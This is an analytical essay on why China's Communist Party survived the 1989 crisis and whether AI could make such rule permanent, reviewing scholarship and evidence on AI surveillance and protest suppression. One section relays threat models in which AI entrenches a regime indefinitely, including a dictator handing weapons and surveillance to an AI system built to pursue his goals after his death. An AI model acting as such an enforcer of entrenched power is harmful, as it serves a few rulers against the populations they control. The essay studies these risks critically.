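# The Chinese Communist Party's survival after Tiananmen as a precedent for AI-entrenched authoritarian rule

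## The crisis of 1989 and the argument built on it

The Chinese Communist Party has governed China since October 1949. In the spring of 1989 it faced a protest movement that spread to hundreds of cities, and on the night of 3–4 June it broke the movement with troops and tanks. Over the next two and a half years communist rule ended in Eastern Europe and then in the Soviet Union. The Chinese party stayed in power, and political scientists have argued about why ever since. Its survival with informers and paper files also bears on the newer question of whether a dictatorship with advanced AI could survive any crisis.

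### From the protests to the end of the Soviet Union

The protests began after Hu Yaobang died on 15 April 1989. Hu had led the party until 1987, when Deng Xiaoping, China's paramount leader, pushed him out. Students gathered in Tiananmen Square in central Beijing to mourn Hu, and stayed to demand a freer press, action against corrupt officials and talks with the government. Prices had risen by almost a fifth the year before, and many workers joined in. In mid-May the students started a hunger strike.

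The leadership split over how to respond. Zhao Ziyang, the party's general secretary, wanted dialogue. Li Peng, the premier, replied that letting students "negotiate with the Party and government as equals" would negate the party's leadership and the whole socialist system. Andrew Nathan's *Authoritarian Impermanence* (2009) treats this exchange as central to the crisis. Deng sided with Li. The government declared martial law on 20 May, but crowds of Beijing residents blocked the first army columns, and for two weeks the order had little effect. The army then returned with more than 180,000 troops, according to Yangyang Cheng's *To Outlive Tyranny* (2025), and soldiers fired on people in the streets leading to the square. Nobody has established how many died; the official figure was about 200 civilians, and other estimates run into the thousands. Zhao lost his post in June and lived under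 house arrest until his death in 2005.

On 4 June, the day the army cleared the square, Poles voted in a partly free election, and the opposition movement Solidarity won almost every seat open to it. By the end of the year the communist parties of Hungary, East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria had all given up their monopoly on power, and a firing squad had shot Romania's dictator, Nicolae Ceaușescu. Mongolia, Yugoslavia and Albania followed. In August 1991 a coup by hardliners in Moscow failed, and in December the Soviet Union dissolved.

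Soviet rule lasted 74 years, from 1917 to 1991. The Chinese Communist Party had ruled longer than that by the end of 2023. As of December 2026 it has ruled for 77 years, 37 of them since the killings in Beijing.

*Authoritarian Resilience* (Nathan 2003) acknowledges that "many China specialists and democracy theorists—myself among them" expected the regime to fall as others had. That was a reasonable prediction in the autumn of 1989. Scholars of dictatorship held that such systems are inherently fragile because they have weak legitimacy, rely too much on coercion, centralise too many decisions and let personal power override rules. The party had just displayed all of these faults. A secret Politburo resolution of 1987 had given Deng and two other elders the right to intervene in its decisions, and in 1989 the elders used their power to bypass the Politburo and impose a new general secretary,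 Jiang Zemin. By then, Deng had removed both of his chosen successors.

### The argument in four premises

The argument about AI moves between two kinds of government, authoritarian and totalitarian. An authoritarian regime permits no real contest for power but leaves much of private life alone. A totalitarian regime demands complete subservience in politics, private life and belief. Authoritarianism is the looser term. Nathan calls it a residual category that includes every system without free competition for the highest posts, however little those systems otherwise share.

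Stable totalitarianism is totalitarian rule that lasts for centuries, millennia or for ever. Stephen Clare described the danger in *Risks of stable totalitarianism* (2024), a profile for 80,000 Hours, which advises people on which global problems to work on. To last that long, a regime has to achieve entrenchment, which means becoming so secure that neither its people, its rivals nor its own insiders can end it. Writers on the subject call permanent entrenchment "lock-in".

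With those terms in hand, the argument from the party's survival runs as follows:

1. In 1989 the party met the kind of crisis that ended similar regimes, and it survived.
2. It survived because it studied those regimes' failures and changed its methods.
3. AI strengthens those methods.
4. AI can also remove whatever else would end such a regime.

If all four hold, a regime equipped with AI could last indefinitely.

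This argument is a reconstruction. Its first half comes mostly from people who study China and its second half mostly from people who worry about AI, and the two groups seldom cite each other. The claims about 1989 and the party's methods are history, but the claim that AI can remove every remaining threat is largely a forecast. The conclusion depends mostly on that forecast. Without it, the argument shows only that the regime has become better at handling familiar kinds of trouble, not that it will never fall. *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem* (Jie (Jason) Lian, 2026) disputes the forecast on the grounds that surveillance can find opponents, but people still have to act against them, and those people can refuse.

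The party's record since 1989 is evidence about how long an authoritarian regime can last, rather than a totalitarian one. Under Mao, the party had tried to direct most of private life. By 1989 it had stopped, and it loosened its hold further in the boom that followed. Using its record as evidence for stable totalitarianism would require showing that the party would have survived equally well while demanding far more of its people. The record cannot show that, and leaving people alone may have been part of how the party survived.

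### Who uses the precedent, and for what

Clare's profile names three forces that have brought down totalitarian regimes. The first is external competition, which ended Nazi Germany, Fascist Italy, imperial Japan and the Khmer Rouge when they lost wars. The second is internal resistance, which can come from rival political groups or from the population. The third is the succession problem, the danger that a regime splits, softens or collapses when its leader dies or leaves office. Clare's example is the Soviet Union, which fell apart a few years after Mikhail Gorbachev took over.

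According to Clare, AI could in principle defeat each of them. A state with much better AI than its rivals could conquer them or threaten them into compliance. Surveillance, lie detection and autonomous weapons could stop resistance before it grew. And a dictator could hand the state's weapons and surveillance to an AI system instructed to keep pursuing the same goals after the dictator's death. Many copies of the system and error-correcting software could keep those goals from drifting. Clare puts the probability of the outcome at well under 1 percent.

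Clare's profile does not discuss the party's survival after 1989. It mentions China only for the Great Leap Forward and the Cultural Revolution, as examples of the harm totalitarian rule does. The regimes whose lifespans he compares are the Nazis, the Soviets (he gives them 79 years, but they lasted 74) and North Korea's Kim dynasty. Yet one of the routes he describes fits China closely. In it, the government of a single large country uses AI to control its own population indefinitely, without conquering anyone, and with technology it may have bought, copied or stolen. The omission is a little surprising, because in 1989 the party overcame mass resistance and a succession fight at the same time, without AI.

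Later work from the same organisation extends the concern beyond regimes of this type. 80,000 Hours' August 2024 newsletter, *Why Orwell would hate AI*, restates Clare's three forces for a wider audience. In *Extreme power concentration*, Rose Hadshar warns that AI could let small groups as well as authoritarian leaders entrench themselves. Her podcast interview with 80,000 Hours opens with a scenario in which a handful of oligarchs quietly run the United States.

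In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, writes that the Chinese Communist Party has "hands down the clearest path" to an AI-enabled totalitarian state, and that this may even be the default outcome within China. But his argument, in the chapter on the seizure of power, is based on present conditions: China is second only to the United States in AI, its government is autocratic, and it already runs a high-tech surveillance state, which it has used against the Uyghurs. That reasoning doesn't depend on how the party survived 1989 and would apply equally to a ten-year-old regime.

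The same is true of the political scientist Rory Truex, who comes nearest to the argument's conclusion in *Will AI Create Permanent Dictatorships?* (2026). Truex told two fellow China scholars, Jennifer Pan and Molly Roberts, that he had been worried that the Chinese government had "invented its way out of the problem of revolution" with cameras, facial recognition and control of information. Pan and Roberts partly changed his mind, mainly by arguing that citizens adapt to new technology too.

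Arguments that do start from the party's survival are found in writing about China. Fortune (2014) gave an unusually clear account on the twenty-fifth anniversary of the killings. It said the regime had come "perilously close to collapse", concluded that it must stop protests at the earliest possible stage, whatever the cost, and built a vast apparatus of informers and police to do so. A Carnegie Endowment commentary (2019) comes closer to an argument about technology. It notes that the party disappointed both those who expected capitalism to undermine it and those who expected a new middle class to liberalise it, and suggests that one reason was "arguably" the new means of control it had acquired.

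Nicholas Bequelin, a China specialist at Yale Law School, connects this history to AI in *Shooting the Suns* (The Ideas Letter, April 2026). He writes that the party's "near-death experience in 1989" and the Soviet collapse taught its leaders to detect grievances before they became political challenges. He calls the party a "Darwinian-Leninist" organisation, one that rules from the top down and constantly adapts. It used street cameras in the 1990s, internet filtering soon after and the mass collection of personal data to monitor society, and AI now looks likely to magnify that ability. His account covers the first three premises but not the fourth, since he never argues that the party's rule has become permanent. He ends with the worry that American and Chinese surveillance are becoming more alike.

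So the writer who most fully connects 1989 to AI draws no conclusion about permanence, and those who do discuss permanence base their arguments on what AI can do or on what China's police do today. An error in the history of 1989 would therefore not weaken Amodei's warning, but it would weaken any version of the argument that treats the party's long survival as evidence.

### Was it the same kind of crisis?

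Whether the party faced the same crisis that brought down other communist parties depends on how one defines the crisis. Nathan offers a usable test in his description of the Tiananmen pattern, which combines three things: a large body of disaffected citizens, an event that leads scattered groups to believe the moment has come, and a split in the leadership that makes its response hesitant. China had all three in 1989, with anger over inflation and corruption, Hu's death, and the quarrel between Zhao and Li. East Germany and Czechoslovakia went through something recognisably similar that autumn.

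The regimes differed, however, in what kept them in power. Most of the Eastern European governments owed their existence to the Soviet army, which had crushed revolts in East Germany in 1953 and Hungary in 1956 and a reform movement in Czechoslovakia in 1968. Once Gorbachev made clear that he would not send troops again, those governments had to face their own people without Soviet military support. The Chinese party did not depend on a foreign army. It had won a civil war with its own, which, as ChinaFile's *The End of the Chinese Revolution* points out, had always had more political influence than its Soviet counterpart. China's protests were also urban, while about three in four of its people still lived in the countryside.

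The Soviet Union is the fairer comparison, since it too had made its own revolution. But Nathan lists burdens that China did not share: an arms race it could not afford, a federal constitution that gave its republics the right to secede, and a population that was more than half minorities, against 5 or 6 percent in China. (Censuses of the period put the shares at just under half and about 8 percent, so the contrast holds.) The Soviet state could break up along the borders of its republics, while most of China had no comparable internal borders.

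Weeks after the Moscow coup failed in 1991, an article in The New York Review of Books compared it with Beijing in 1989 and attributed the different outcomes to one man's choice. Hardliners in both capitals turned to force. In Beijing the chief reformer, Deng, joined them, and his authority was "just sufficient" to overcome divisions in the military. The article argued that Soviet communism might conceivably have survived if Gorbachev had done the same. That claim can't be tested, but it fits what happened elsewhere. In Leipzig on 9 October 1989, the East German authorities had forces ready but did not use them against some 70,000 marchers. In Romania, Ceaușescu did have protesters shot, but he fell within days because the army changed sides. A government willing to kill also needed soldiers who would keep obeying, and in Beijing their obedience was less certain than the outcome suggests,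 since one general refused his orders.

China was also not the only survivor. Of the fifteen communist states in 1989 (excluding Africa's Marxist governments and a few shorter-lived cases elsewhere), ten had lost their communist governments by 1992, leaving China, Vietnam, Laos, Cuba and North Korea. None of the other four had faced mass protests in its capital on anything like Beijing's scale, so the first premise holds but rests on only one clear case of a communist regime surviving the full crisis of that year.

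The four other surviving communist regimes weaken the second premise more, that the party survived because of what it learned. Vietnam and Laos, like China, had begun market reforms by the end of the 1980s. Cuba changed its economy reluctantly and only in part, and North Korea hardly changed its economy at all, even during a famine in the 1990s that killed at least hundreds of thousands of people. Since regimes that barely adapted also lasted, adaptation cannot be the whole explanation. A home-grown revolution does not fully explain survival either. It distinguishes China, Vietnam and Cuba from Poland and Bulgaria, but the regimes in Yugoslavia and Albania also came from home-grown revolutions and fell, while North Korea's government began under Soviet occupation and survived.

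The party could not have survived the 1989 crisis by studying the collapse of communist governments in Eastern Europe, because none had fallen when the army moved into Beijing on 3 June. Its leaders had watched Poland's rulers negotiate with Solidarity that spring and may have taken that as a warning. What they learned from the later collapses can help explain only the party's survival in the 37 years since.

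## Why the party survived: institutions, Soviet lessons and rival explanations

Two explanations dominate the debate about how the party survived after 1989. Andrew Nathan credited rules that its leaders had begun to follow. David Shambaugh, a political scientist at George Washington University, credited its study of other communist parties' mistakes. If either is right, the party survived largely by changing its methods, as the second premise holds. Only Shambaugh, though, gives much weight to learning from fallen regimes. Critics think economic growth or the use of police and soldiers mattered more.

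### Nathan's case for institutions

In *Authoritarian Resilience*, Nathan argued that the party had undergone "institutionalization", meaning that written and unwritten rules increasingly constrained its leaders. He found this in how they handed over power, promoted officials, divided work among agencies, and let ordinary people complain.

His main evidence was the handover then under way from Jiang Zemin to Hu Jintao, who replaced Jiang as general secretary in November 2002. Mao's chosen heirs had ended up dead or deposed, and Deng had removed two of his own. Jiang served out his time and left, partly because of a rule the Politburo had adopted in 1997 against reappointing senior leaders past 70. Jiang was already 71 when the rule was adopted, so he declared himself a one-time exception and promised to go in 2002. He also didn't pick Hu, whom Deng had put in line ten years earlier. Nathan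 thought the rules would hold because the factions balanced one another and nobody had the power to break the rules.

Nathan traced the new leaders' rise to 1980, when Deng told party leaders to look for officials of about 40 with better education and technical training. In 1983 the party's personnel department listed the most promising, including Hu Jintao and the next premier, Wen Jiabao. Five of the nine men on the new Politburo Standing Committee, the party's top body, had already been full or alternate members of the Central Committee in 1982. Factions still fought over posts, but according to Nathan they had to choose among people who had performed well in difficult jobs for two decades.

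He also saw institutions becoming more specialised. The party's ideologists interfered less in economic policy, the national legislature had begun to alter bills, and the army promoted more officers for their professional skill.

The channels for complaint worked mostly at the local level. A 1989 law allowed citizens to sue government agencies, and they brought 98,600 suits in 1999. The share of plaintiffs who won or got a favourable settlement ranged from 27 to about 40 percent over the years. Government offices also took petitions by letter or in person. These channels handled complaints one at a time and directed people's anger at particular local officials, so disputes over pensions or land seldom grew into conflicts with the party.

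Nathan judged the public's attitude to the regime from a 1993 national survey, in which 94.1 percent agreed that "we should trust and obey the government" because it ultimately serves the people's interests. That number is hard to take at face value, because four years after the killings in Beijing people had good reason to give an interviewer the safe answer. The lawsuits are better evidence, because suing an agency takes time and carries some risk, though using the courts doesn't show loyalty.

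Nathan concluded that China had moved from totalitarianism to "a classic authoritarian regime". In his account, the party survived partly by giving up utopian ideology and charismatic leadership, empowering technocrats, making its bureaucracy more regular and reducing its control over private speech and action.

Bruce Gilley, who had just written a book with Nathan about the new leadership, disagreed in the same journal issue. Both men relied on *Disidai*, a Chinese book that drew on leaked party personnel files, but in *The Limits of Authoritarian Resilience*, Gilley (2003) read the files as a record of factional manoeuvre. In his account, Jiang had proposed the age rule to get rid of a rival, Qiao Shi, and in 2002 pushed out another, Li Ruihuan, who was only 68. Seven of the nine Standing Committee members owed their seats to factional loyalty. Xi Jinping, then a rising provincial official,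 had joined the Central Committee in 1997 after the congress delegates failed to elect him. Gilley attributed the smooth handover to the luck of Deng having settled it in advance, rather than to a system for managing succession.

Gilley also objected that scholars had made this mistake before. An article from 1978 had made many of Nathan's arguments. Since 1949 the party had gone through several rounds of consolidation, and each had ended when a crisis or a succession concentrated power in a few hands again. He expected the rules to break down again but did not expect the regime to fall, because it had six million police and soldiers and faced no organised opposition.

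A rule adopted for selfish reasons can still come to bind people, and this one did for about ten years. Gilley named the 2007 party congress as a likely point of failure because two powerful men would be old by then, Luo Gan over 70 and Zeng Qinghong 68, but both retired. In 2012–13 Hu handed over the party, the army and the state presidency on schedule, which no Chinese communist leader had done before.

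### What the party learned from the Soviet collapse

Shambaugh's book *China's Communist Party: Atrophy and Adaptation* (2008) describes the party as atrophying and adapting at the same time. Atrophy is its gradual loss of control over intellectual, social, economic and political life, which he considers normal in an ageing communist regime. Adaptation is what the party does to slow that loss. At the book's launch, he said he had assumed that party researchers were studying the Soviet collapse but had not realised how extensively (Brookings Institution transcript, *China's Communist Party*, 2008). They also studied Syria, Saddam Hussein's Iraq, Turkey, Latin America and the social democracies of northern Europe.

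Zeng Qinghong, Jiang's closest ally, sponsored the main study of the Soviet collapse, which ran from 1993 to 2004, according to The Diplomat's *The CCP's Changing Understanding of the Soviet Union's Collapse*. Zuo Fengrong's *A Review of Chinese Scholarship on the Collapse of the Soviet Union*, translated by the Washington think tank CSIS, records that Jiang called in 1996 for research into the "deep-seated causes". Western scholars generally blamed Mikhail Gorbachev, but Chinese researchers looked further back, to Stalin's personality cult. They came to admire Nikita Khrushchev, whom Mao had denounced, as the first great communist reformer. They concluded that the Soviet party had a rigid organisation, a dogmatic ideology and entrenched elites, and that the economy was stagnant.

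Reports differ on how many causes Shambaugh lists. He told the Brookings audience that his table had more than 60. The Diplomat gives 44, though its breakdown adds up to 52. *China Expert* (Dunleavy 2015), an account of a later talk, gives 25. Different ways of grouping the entries may explain some of the gap. The Diplomat's breakdown attributes only two causes to the West and the rest to faults of the Soviet system or mistakes by Moscow.

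The Central Committee turned the diagnosis into policy at a plenum, one of its full meetings, in September 2004, with a decision on strengthening the party's capacity to govern. Shambaugh grouped the reforms of that period under five heads:

- **Membership.** The party recruited private businesspeople, whom Jiang had made ideologically acceptable in 2001, and promoted younger leaders.
- **Training.** Officials had to attend party schools, of which there were about 2,800 outside Beijing. Shambaugh reckoned that ideology took up at most a tenth of the courses, and the rest covered such things as budgeting and running a city.
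- **Discipline.** The party's anti-corruption body punished about 110,000 officials a year and expelled 25,000.
- **Local branches.** The party tried to revive its 3.5 million local organisations, and put proposed appointments up for public comment.
- **Consultation and voting.** About 80 percent of village governments, and 20 percent of village party committees, held elections with more than one candidate.

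All of this fits the second premise well. But Joseph Y.S. Cheng (2008), reviewing the book in *David Shambaugh, China's Communist Party*, found that Shambaugh sets out the views of six Chinese scholars from official think tanks without tracing their influence on the leadership or connecting particular studies to particular policies. Cheng also found that Shambaugh does not explain why most of the organisational reforms began only after 2002, even though corruption was not new. The timing is a further problem because by 2002 the party had already survived the years in which outsiders thought it most likely to fall. Shambaugh's host at Brookings recalled that in January 1990 a leading China scholar had given it six months to live.

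Martin Dimitrov, a political scientist at Tulane University, makes a stronger case that the party learned, drawing partly on documents it meant only for its own officials. His book *The Adaptability of the Chinese Communist Party* (2024) argues that the leadership identified four threats in the events of 1989–91 and devised a response to each. It responded to economic stagnation by giving private business more room, and to social discontent by expanding welfare. It countered ideological subversion by promoting Chinese films, music and other culture to displace Western imports. It countered political pluralism by drawing potential rivals into the party, whose membership has doubled since 1987 to more than 99 million.

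The party's handling of state-owned factories comes closest to what Cheng found missing, because a specific lesson led to a specific policy early enough to matter. Urban workers had joined the 1989 protests partly because they feared losing lifetime jobs. In Eastern Europe, rapid reform then brought mass unemployment, and voters threw out the politicians responsible. The Chinese leadership put off restructuring its inefficient state firms until the second half of the 1990s, and let workers buy their homes below the market price.

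Dimitrov shows that leaders adopted these measures to avoid collapse, but not that the regime would have collapsed without them. He allows that repression and ideology may be enough for survival, as in North Korea, and credits adaptation with China's prosperity.

### A different lesson under Xi

In 2011, the twentieth anniversary of the Soviet collapse, the party studied it again and came to different conclusions. According to The Diplomat, the party blamed Gorbachev for pursuing democracy, privatising state firms too fast and giving up the Soviet party's monopoly on ideology, and blamed the West for cultivating a "fifth column" inside the Soviet Union. It paid much less attention to the structural faults that had filled the earlier study.

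Xi, who became general secretary in November 2012, dropped them altogether. Early in his rule he told officials that the Soviet party fell because it had allowed people to repudiate its history, including Lenin and Stalin. He said this "historical nihilism" had confused people's thinking until local party branches stopped working and the party lost control even of the army. In 2018 China passed a law protecting the reputation of revolutionary heroes, and in 2021 the party made officials across the country study a documentary that presented Xi's version of the collapse.

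The two lessons imply nearly opposite policies. The first study had listed excessive concentration of power among the causes of the Soviet collapse, and Xi concentrated power. According to *The Coming Chinese Crackup* (Shambaugh, 2015), by 2015 the party had reversed every political reform of 2000–2008 except the training of officials. The party survived under both policies, so its survival can't show which reading of the Soviet collapse was correct, or whether either made much difference. If any change of course counts as learning, the second premise amounts to little more than the claim that the party has adopted various policies and is still in power.

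Xi's account of the Soviet collapse may also have served to justify a crackdown that had already begun for other reasons. Shambaugh dates the crackdown to September 2009, soon after riots in Tibet and Xinjiang. In The New York Times' *Q. and A.: David Shambaugh on the Risks to Chinese Communist Rule* (2015), he attributes it largely to an "Iron Quadrangle" of propaganda officials, internal security, the armed forces and state-owned companies. He says they persuaded Hu that the party was losing control, and their budgets grew as a result.

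The campaign has even made the Soviet Union harder to study. Shen Zhihua, one of China's best-known Soviet historians, bought his own collection of Soviet archives in the 1990s and once presented his findings to Jiang. A former student told The Diplomat that new restrictions have forced Shen to move his research away from Russia. The party would presumably have wanted his work if it had kept learning from the Soviet case.

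### Growth, fear of disorder, revolution and force

Economic growth is the most familiar rival explanation. Most people's living standards rose for decades, and Nathan put this first in his list of alternatives. But growth can't fully explain why authoritarian regimes survive, because North Korea's survived a famine. Growth also didn't prevent riots in Tibet in March 2008, even though, as Cheng notes, Tibet's economy had been growing faster than the provincial average since 1999.

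Growth also owed less to institutional learning than one might think, because the most important economic decision of the period depended on a retired leader and his support in the army. Market reform began in 1978 but nearly stalled after 1989. Jiang ignored Deng's efforts to revive it in 1991, and changed course only after Deng, then 87, toured southern China in early 1992 and the army openly supported him. Joseph Fewsmith of Boston University recounts this in *Authoritarian Resilience Revisited* (2019), his published debate with Nathan.

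Another explanation is fear of disorder. Russia's economy collapsed in the 1990s, and the party used it as a warning. Nathan thought this had persuaded most Chinese, including intellectuals, that political reform was dangerous. The Soviet collapse may therefore have helped the party more by frightening the public than by teaching its leaders.

Revolutionary origins may have helped too. Ford Hart argues in *Soviet Lessons for China Watching* that communist regimes that came to power through their own struggle are very tough, and are mortally vulnerable to quarrels among their leaders rather than to popular revolt or foreign pressure. That fits Beijing in 1989, where the elders stayed united. Dimitrov doubts a related argument, that revolutions produce parties with unusually strong organisations, because such parties have been smaller as a share of the population than those that outsiders installed.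 But a small party can still be united, and Yugoslavia and Albania remain the harder cases for any argument from revolutionary origins.

Coercion, Gilley's explanation, is the factor most likely to have been necessary, since all five surviving communist regimes rely on it and not all of them grew or reformed. But it wasn't sufficient, because East Germany's government fell despite having the Stasi. At Brookings, Shambaugh called China's security apparatus of 2008 "a far cry" from the Stasi. A large police force helps only if leaders agree to use it and its members obey.

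On this evidence, the party survived mainly because it had force and a leadership united enough to use it, while economic growth and fear of disorder reduced the number of people it had to suppress. Learning from the Soviet Union probably helped with all of these, but nobody has shown that it was decisive. The role of unity matters for the argument about AI because AI could clearly strengthen surveillance and policing but would do less to keep a leadership united.

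### What Xi's rule did to the theory

Events soon weakened Nathan's account. He had expected Jiang to hand over the chairmanship of the Central Military Commission, which commands the army, in March 2003, but Jiang kept it until September 2004, when he was 78.

By 2013 Nathan was reporting a consensus among specialists that the regime's resilience was "approaching its limits". He did not quite agree. In *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* (2013), he judged that fundamental change "continues to look unlikely", and explained why nobody could be sure. People under a dictatorship hide what they want, which the economist Timur Kuran calls "preference falsification", so even if a large majority want change, they may not know that they are a majority. Then some event leads the least fearful to protest. If the state fails to punish them promptly, slightly more cautious people see that they are not alone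 and join in, and their numbers encourage the next group. Nathan thought this had happened in 1989.

He saw reasons why it was less likely to happen again. The police were stronger. The party also tolerated some grumbling and many small protests, so one more protest no longer signalled much. Still, a regime vulnerable to this kind of cascade can look solid until shortly before it falls, so its years of calm are weaker evidence of strength than they seem.

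Shambaugh went further in March 2015, writing in *The Coming Chinese Crackup* that "the endgame of Chinese communist rule has now begun." He pointed to rich people moving abroad, harsher repression, loyalists who were going through the motions, corruption that no campaign could cure, and stalled economic reform. Soon afterwards he told The New York Times that his views were more nuanced than the headline and, as Dunleavy reported, told a university audience that he was predicting "protracted decline". He also said that China had about 75 percent of the Soviet Union's fatal symptoms, up from about half in 2008. More than eleven years later the party still rules. This doesn't refute him, because a protracted decline has no deadline, but it suggests that these symptoms are a poor guide to when a regime will fall.

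In March 2018 Xi had the legislature remove the two-term limit on the presidency. This showed that he meant to stay, though it mattered less in law than it seemed, because the posts that carry real power, general secretary and chairman of the military commission, had never had term limits. Fewsmith concluded that the succession rules had never really existed, and that scholars had mistaken a stalemate between Jiang and Hu, each too weak to dominate, for a system. He argued that control by one man, first Deng, then Jiang and now Xi, stabilised the party.

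Nathan replied that Xi had worked through institutions rather than against them. Xi had purged rivals through the party's existing discipline commission and amended the constitution by the proper procedure, and his followers on the Politburo were all within the age limits. If Xi stayed past 2022, that would be "a single break in the norm". Nathan also repeated that in 2003 he had explained why the regime had not yet collapsed, and had never predicted that it wouldn't collapse.

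This defence concedes much of the original argument. In 2003 the rules counted as institutions because they constrained the leaders, and a constitution that the legislature amends at the leader's wish does not constrain him. More breaks followed in October 2022, when Xi took a third term as general secretary at 69. The party kept a general of 72 on the Politburo and promoted a diplomat of 69 to it, while the premier, Li Keqiang, left at 67. But Nathan had said in 2003 that the rules held because nobody had supreme power. Xi acquired it and the rules gave way, so Nathan was right about why they had held, though he was wrong about how long that condition would last.

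His claim that China had become a classic authoritarian regime is now also in dispute. The political scientist Minxin Pei argues that it has reverted to a "neo-totalitarian state", according to *The Broken China Dream* (2026), the Hoover Institution's announcement of a talk on his book. Hart thinks the party has revived totalitarian methods against the Uyghurs, but that the average member of the Han majority is still freer than in the early years of reform. That describes an authoritarian regime with a totalitarian policy towards some minorities. If Pei is right, the party has survived a return to totalitarian rule, but only for about a decade so far.

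Since 2018 the party has governed without a credible rule for replacing its leader, so rule-bound succession can't be what keeps it in power from year to year. It may still have helped the party through the handovers of 2002 and 2012. A succession rule matters most when a leader dies or steps down, and Xi has done neither.

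## What AI adds to the party's surveillance

The party suppressed dissent for decades before it had AI. In *China's AI-Powered Surveillance State*, Valentin Weber (2025) quotes Minxin Pei's view that the party has relied more on millions of informers and spies, many of them unpaid, than on cameras or AI. The security services use preventive repression, which means identifying and stopping opponents before they act in public. For the third premise to hold, AI has to let the services do this in ways those informers couldn't, or do it far more cheaply.

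### From the camera to the police visit

Weber puts the number of surveillance cameras in China at 700 million, one for every two people. Phones, smart meters and payment apps add more records. Much of this data used to be hard to combine because cities and provinces had bought incompatible systems. From 2017, a drive for "smart policing" pushed provincial police forces to merge their files, as netaskari describes in *Smart Policing with Chinese Characters*. Data-sharing schemes now link Beijing with Tianjin and Hebei, and Shanghai with Jiangsu and Zhejiang, two regions that together hold a fifth of China's population.

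Facial recognition software then identifies people by matching faces on camera to photographs on file, and phone and ticket records show where else they have been. Language models have made searching easier. According to Weber, police can ask for a person in a green hoodie and have the software search hundreds of thousands of cameras.

The software then flags people or events that match a list or a pattern. China Media Project's *Chinese Surveillance Gets the AI Treatment* (2026) describes a patent for a system that alerts police as an incident starts to develop. If the system misses an incident, it reviews the recordings to improve its detection. Other proposed systems combine street cameras, noise sensors, social media posts and reports from social services. Some profiles estimate a person's "political risk" before they have done anything in public, according to Human Rights in China's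 *Digital Rights Report* (May 2026).

After that, somebody usually has to act. Police may visit or detain the person, though software can do milder things by itself, such as blocking a train ticket. Weber counts this dependence on human enforcers as a major vulnerability of the system. He reports that Chinese police still follow the maxim "digital assistants, not digital deciders", and that their robots are allowed to identify suspicious behaviour but not to arrest anyone. *The party's AI* (2025), from the Australian security think tank ASPI, describes how prosecutors, courts and prisons use AI after an arrest.

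The last step is deterrence. People who expect the police to recognise them stay at home, whether or not anyone is watching. In *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026) call this the "panopticon bluff", after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which inmates never know when the guard is looking. They argue that the bluff weakens once people see the system fail.

AI makes the most difference to identifying and flagging, because those steps used to need the most labour. East Germany's Stasi, for example, collected more than its analysts could read.

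### Evidence from local protests

In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) ran the first large test of whether any of this reduces unrest. They took 9,267 local protests, demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020 from a database of news reports. They also searched 2,997,105 government procurement contracts from 2013 to 2019 for those that police and other security agencies had signed with facial recognition companies.

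Police bought more of this technology in the quarter after unrest. That makes its effect hard to measure, because a simple comparison would find the most AI in the most restless places and could make it look useless or even harmful. The economists got round this with the weather, which affects whether people protest but which no police force can choose. They used 18 weather measures, together with whether unrest was happening elsewhere in China on the same day, to predict how much unrest each prefecture (the level of government below a province) would have. Then they asked whether weather that favoured protest produced less of it where police already had more AI. In simplified form, their model is:

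*unrest = a × (police AI) + b × (protest weather) + c × (protest weather × police AI) + controls*

With everything measured in standard deviations, *b* is estimated at about 0.92 and *c* at about −0.23. If a prefecture's stock of police AI is one standard deviation above average, the effect of protest weather therefore falls by a quarter, from 0.92 to 0.69. Where police had also bought cameras, the economists report that the effect fell by half, though their coefficients imply slightly more. Cameras without the AI had no detectable effect, which suggests that recognising people matters more than filming them.

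Although the weather is random, police purchases of AI are not, so the forces that bought it might have been better at their jobs anyway. Beraja and colleagues tested several versions of this objection. AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, did not reduce the weather's effect on unrest, and neither did past unrest. Allowing for earlier police hiring barely changed the result. However, the estimated reduction of a quarter is imprecise, with a standard error half its size, and it applies to the weather's effect on unrest rather than to unrest overall.

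There is also some evidence that AI saves labour. Police forces that bought it hired fewer officers a year later, and more of the new recruits worked at desks.

The contracts helped the firms too. Within two years of its first security contract in a place with recent unrest, a firm had produced about ten more software products, an increase of 48.6 percent. Some were for commercial customers, and the firms became more likely to export. The economists see a possible cycle in which unrest leads the state to buy AI, the purchases improve the technology, and better technology strengthens the state.

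None of this shows that AI keeps the national regime in power. Beraja and colleagues left out events at the national level and compared prefectures with one another in the same quarter, which removes the effect of anything that affects the whole country at once, as the crisis of 1989 did. Protests that depend on the weather are also likely to be less determined. The economists say that they do not attribute China's political stability primarily to AI, though they add "(yet)".

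### Newer systems and an old bureaucracy

Their data end in 2020, before language models entered police work. A 2026 study by C4ADS, a Washington research group, covers more recent purchases by the security services. For the study, Mishel Kondi reviewed about 346,000 procurement records from Tibet, Xinjiang, Inner Mongolia and Hong Kong, some as recent as January 2026. *How China surveils the "Five Poisons"* (Tatlow and Feng, 2026) lists some of the terms in the records. They include an alarm for the "Identification of Non-Han Persons" and references to "11 types and 59 kinds of key persons" and to people who went abroad and did not return. The records show whom officials want to watch, and that ethnicity alone can be enough to make someone a target, but not how well the equipment works. Another C4ADS report (2026) found references to American and Taiwanese technology in data-centre projects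 in Xinjiang, so part of the system still depends on foreign suppliers.

China's security services call building AI into their work "intelligentization". Rinaldi and Mei (2026), in the RAND report *The Future of China's Internal Security Apparatus*, call it "a workaround, not a restructuring". In their account, Xi has centralised political authority over internal security but has not unified the fragmented bureaucracy that does the work. AI platforms are supposed to give the centre a better view of events without that reform. Rinaldi and Mei warn that the effort may create new vulnerabilities as it tries to remove old ones. A platform built on top of rival agencies will probably have to rely on whatever data they agree to share.

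National trends don't show whether the newer systems work. *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence*, by Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues (2026) for the Peace Research Institute Oslo, points out that the China Dissent Monitor has recorded more and more protests while surveillance has grown. It acknowledges that there might have been even more without the surveillance. Official claims have the same weakness. Ji Jing's *AI-empowered safety* (2026), in the state magazine Beijing Review, calls AI a main driver of growing safety in China, where criminal cases fell by 12.8 percent in 2025. The article doesn't estimate what would have happened without AI, and crime figures are weak evidence about dissent anyway.

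### The calibration dilemma

Any system that scores people for risk needs a cut-off. With a low cut-off, police go after many harmless people and anger them, while with a high one they miss real opponents. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this "the autocrat's calibration dilemma", and argue that better AI can't remove it because real opponents are so rare.

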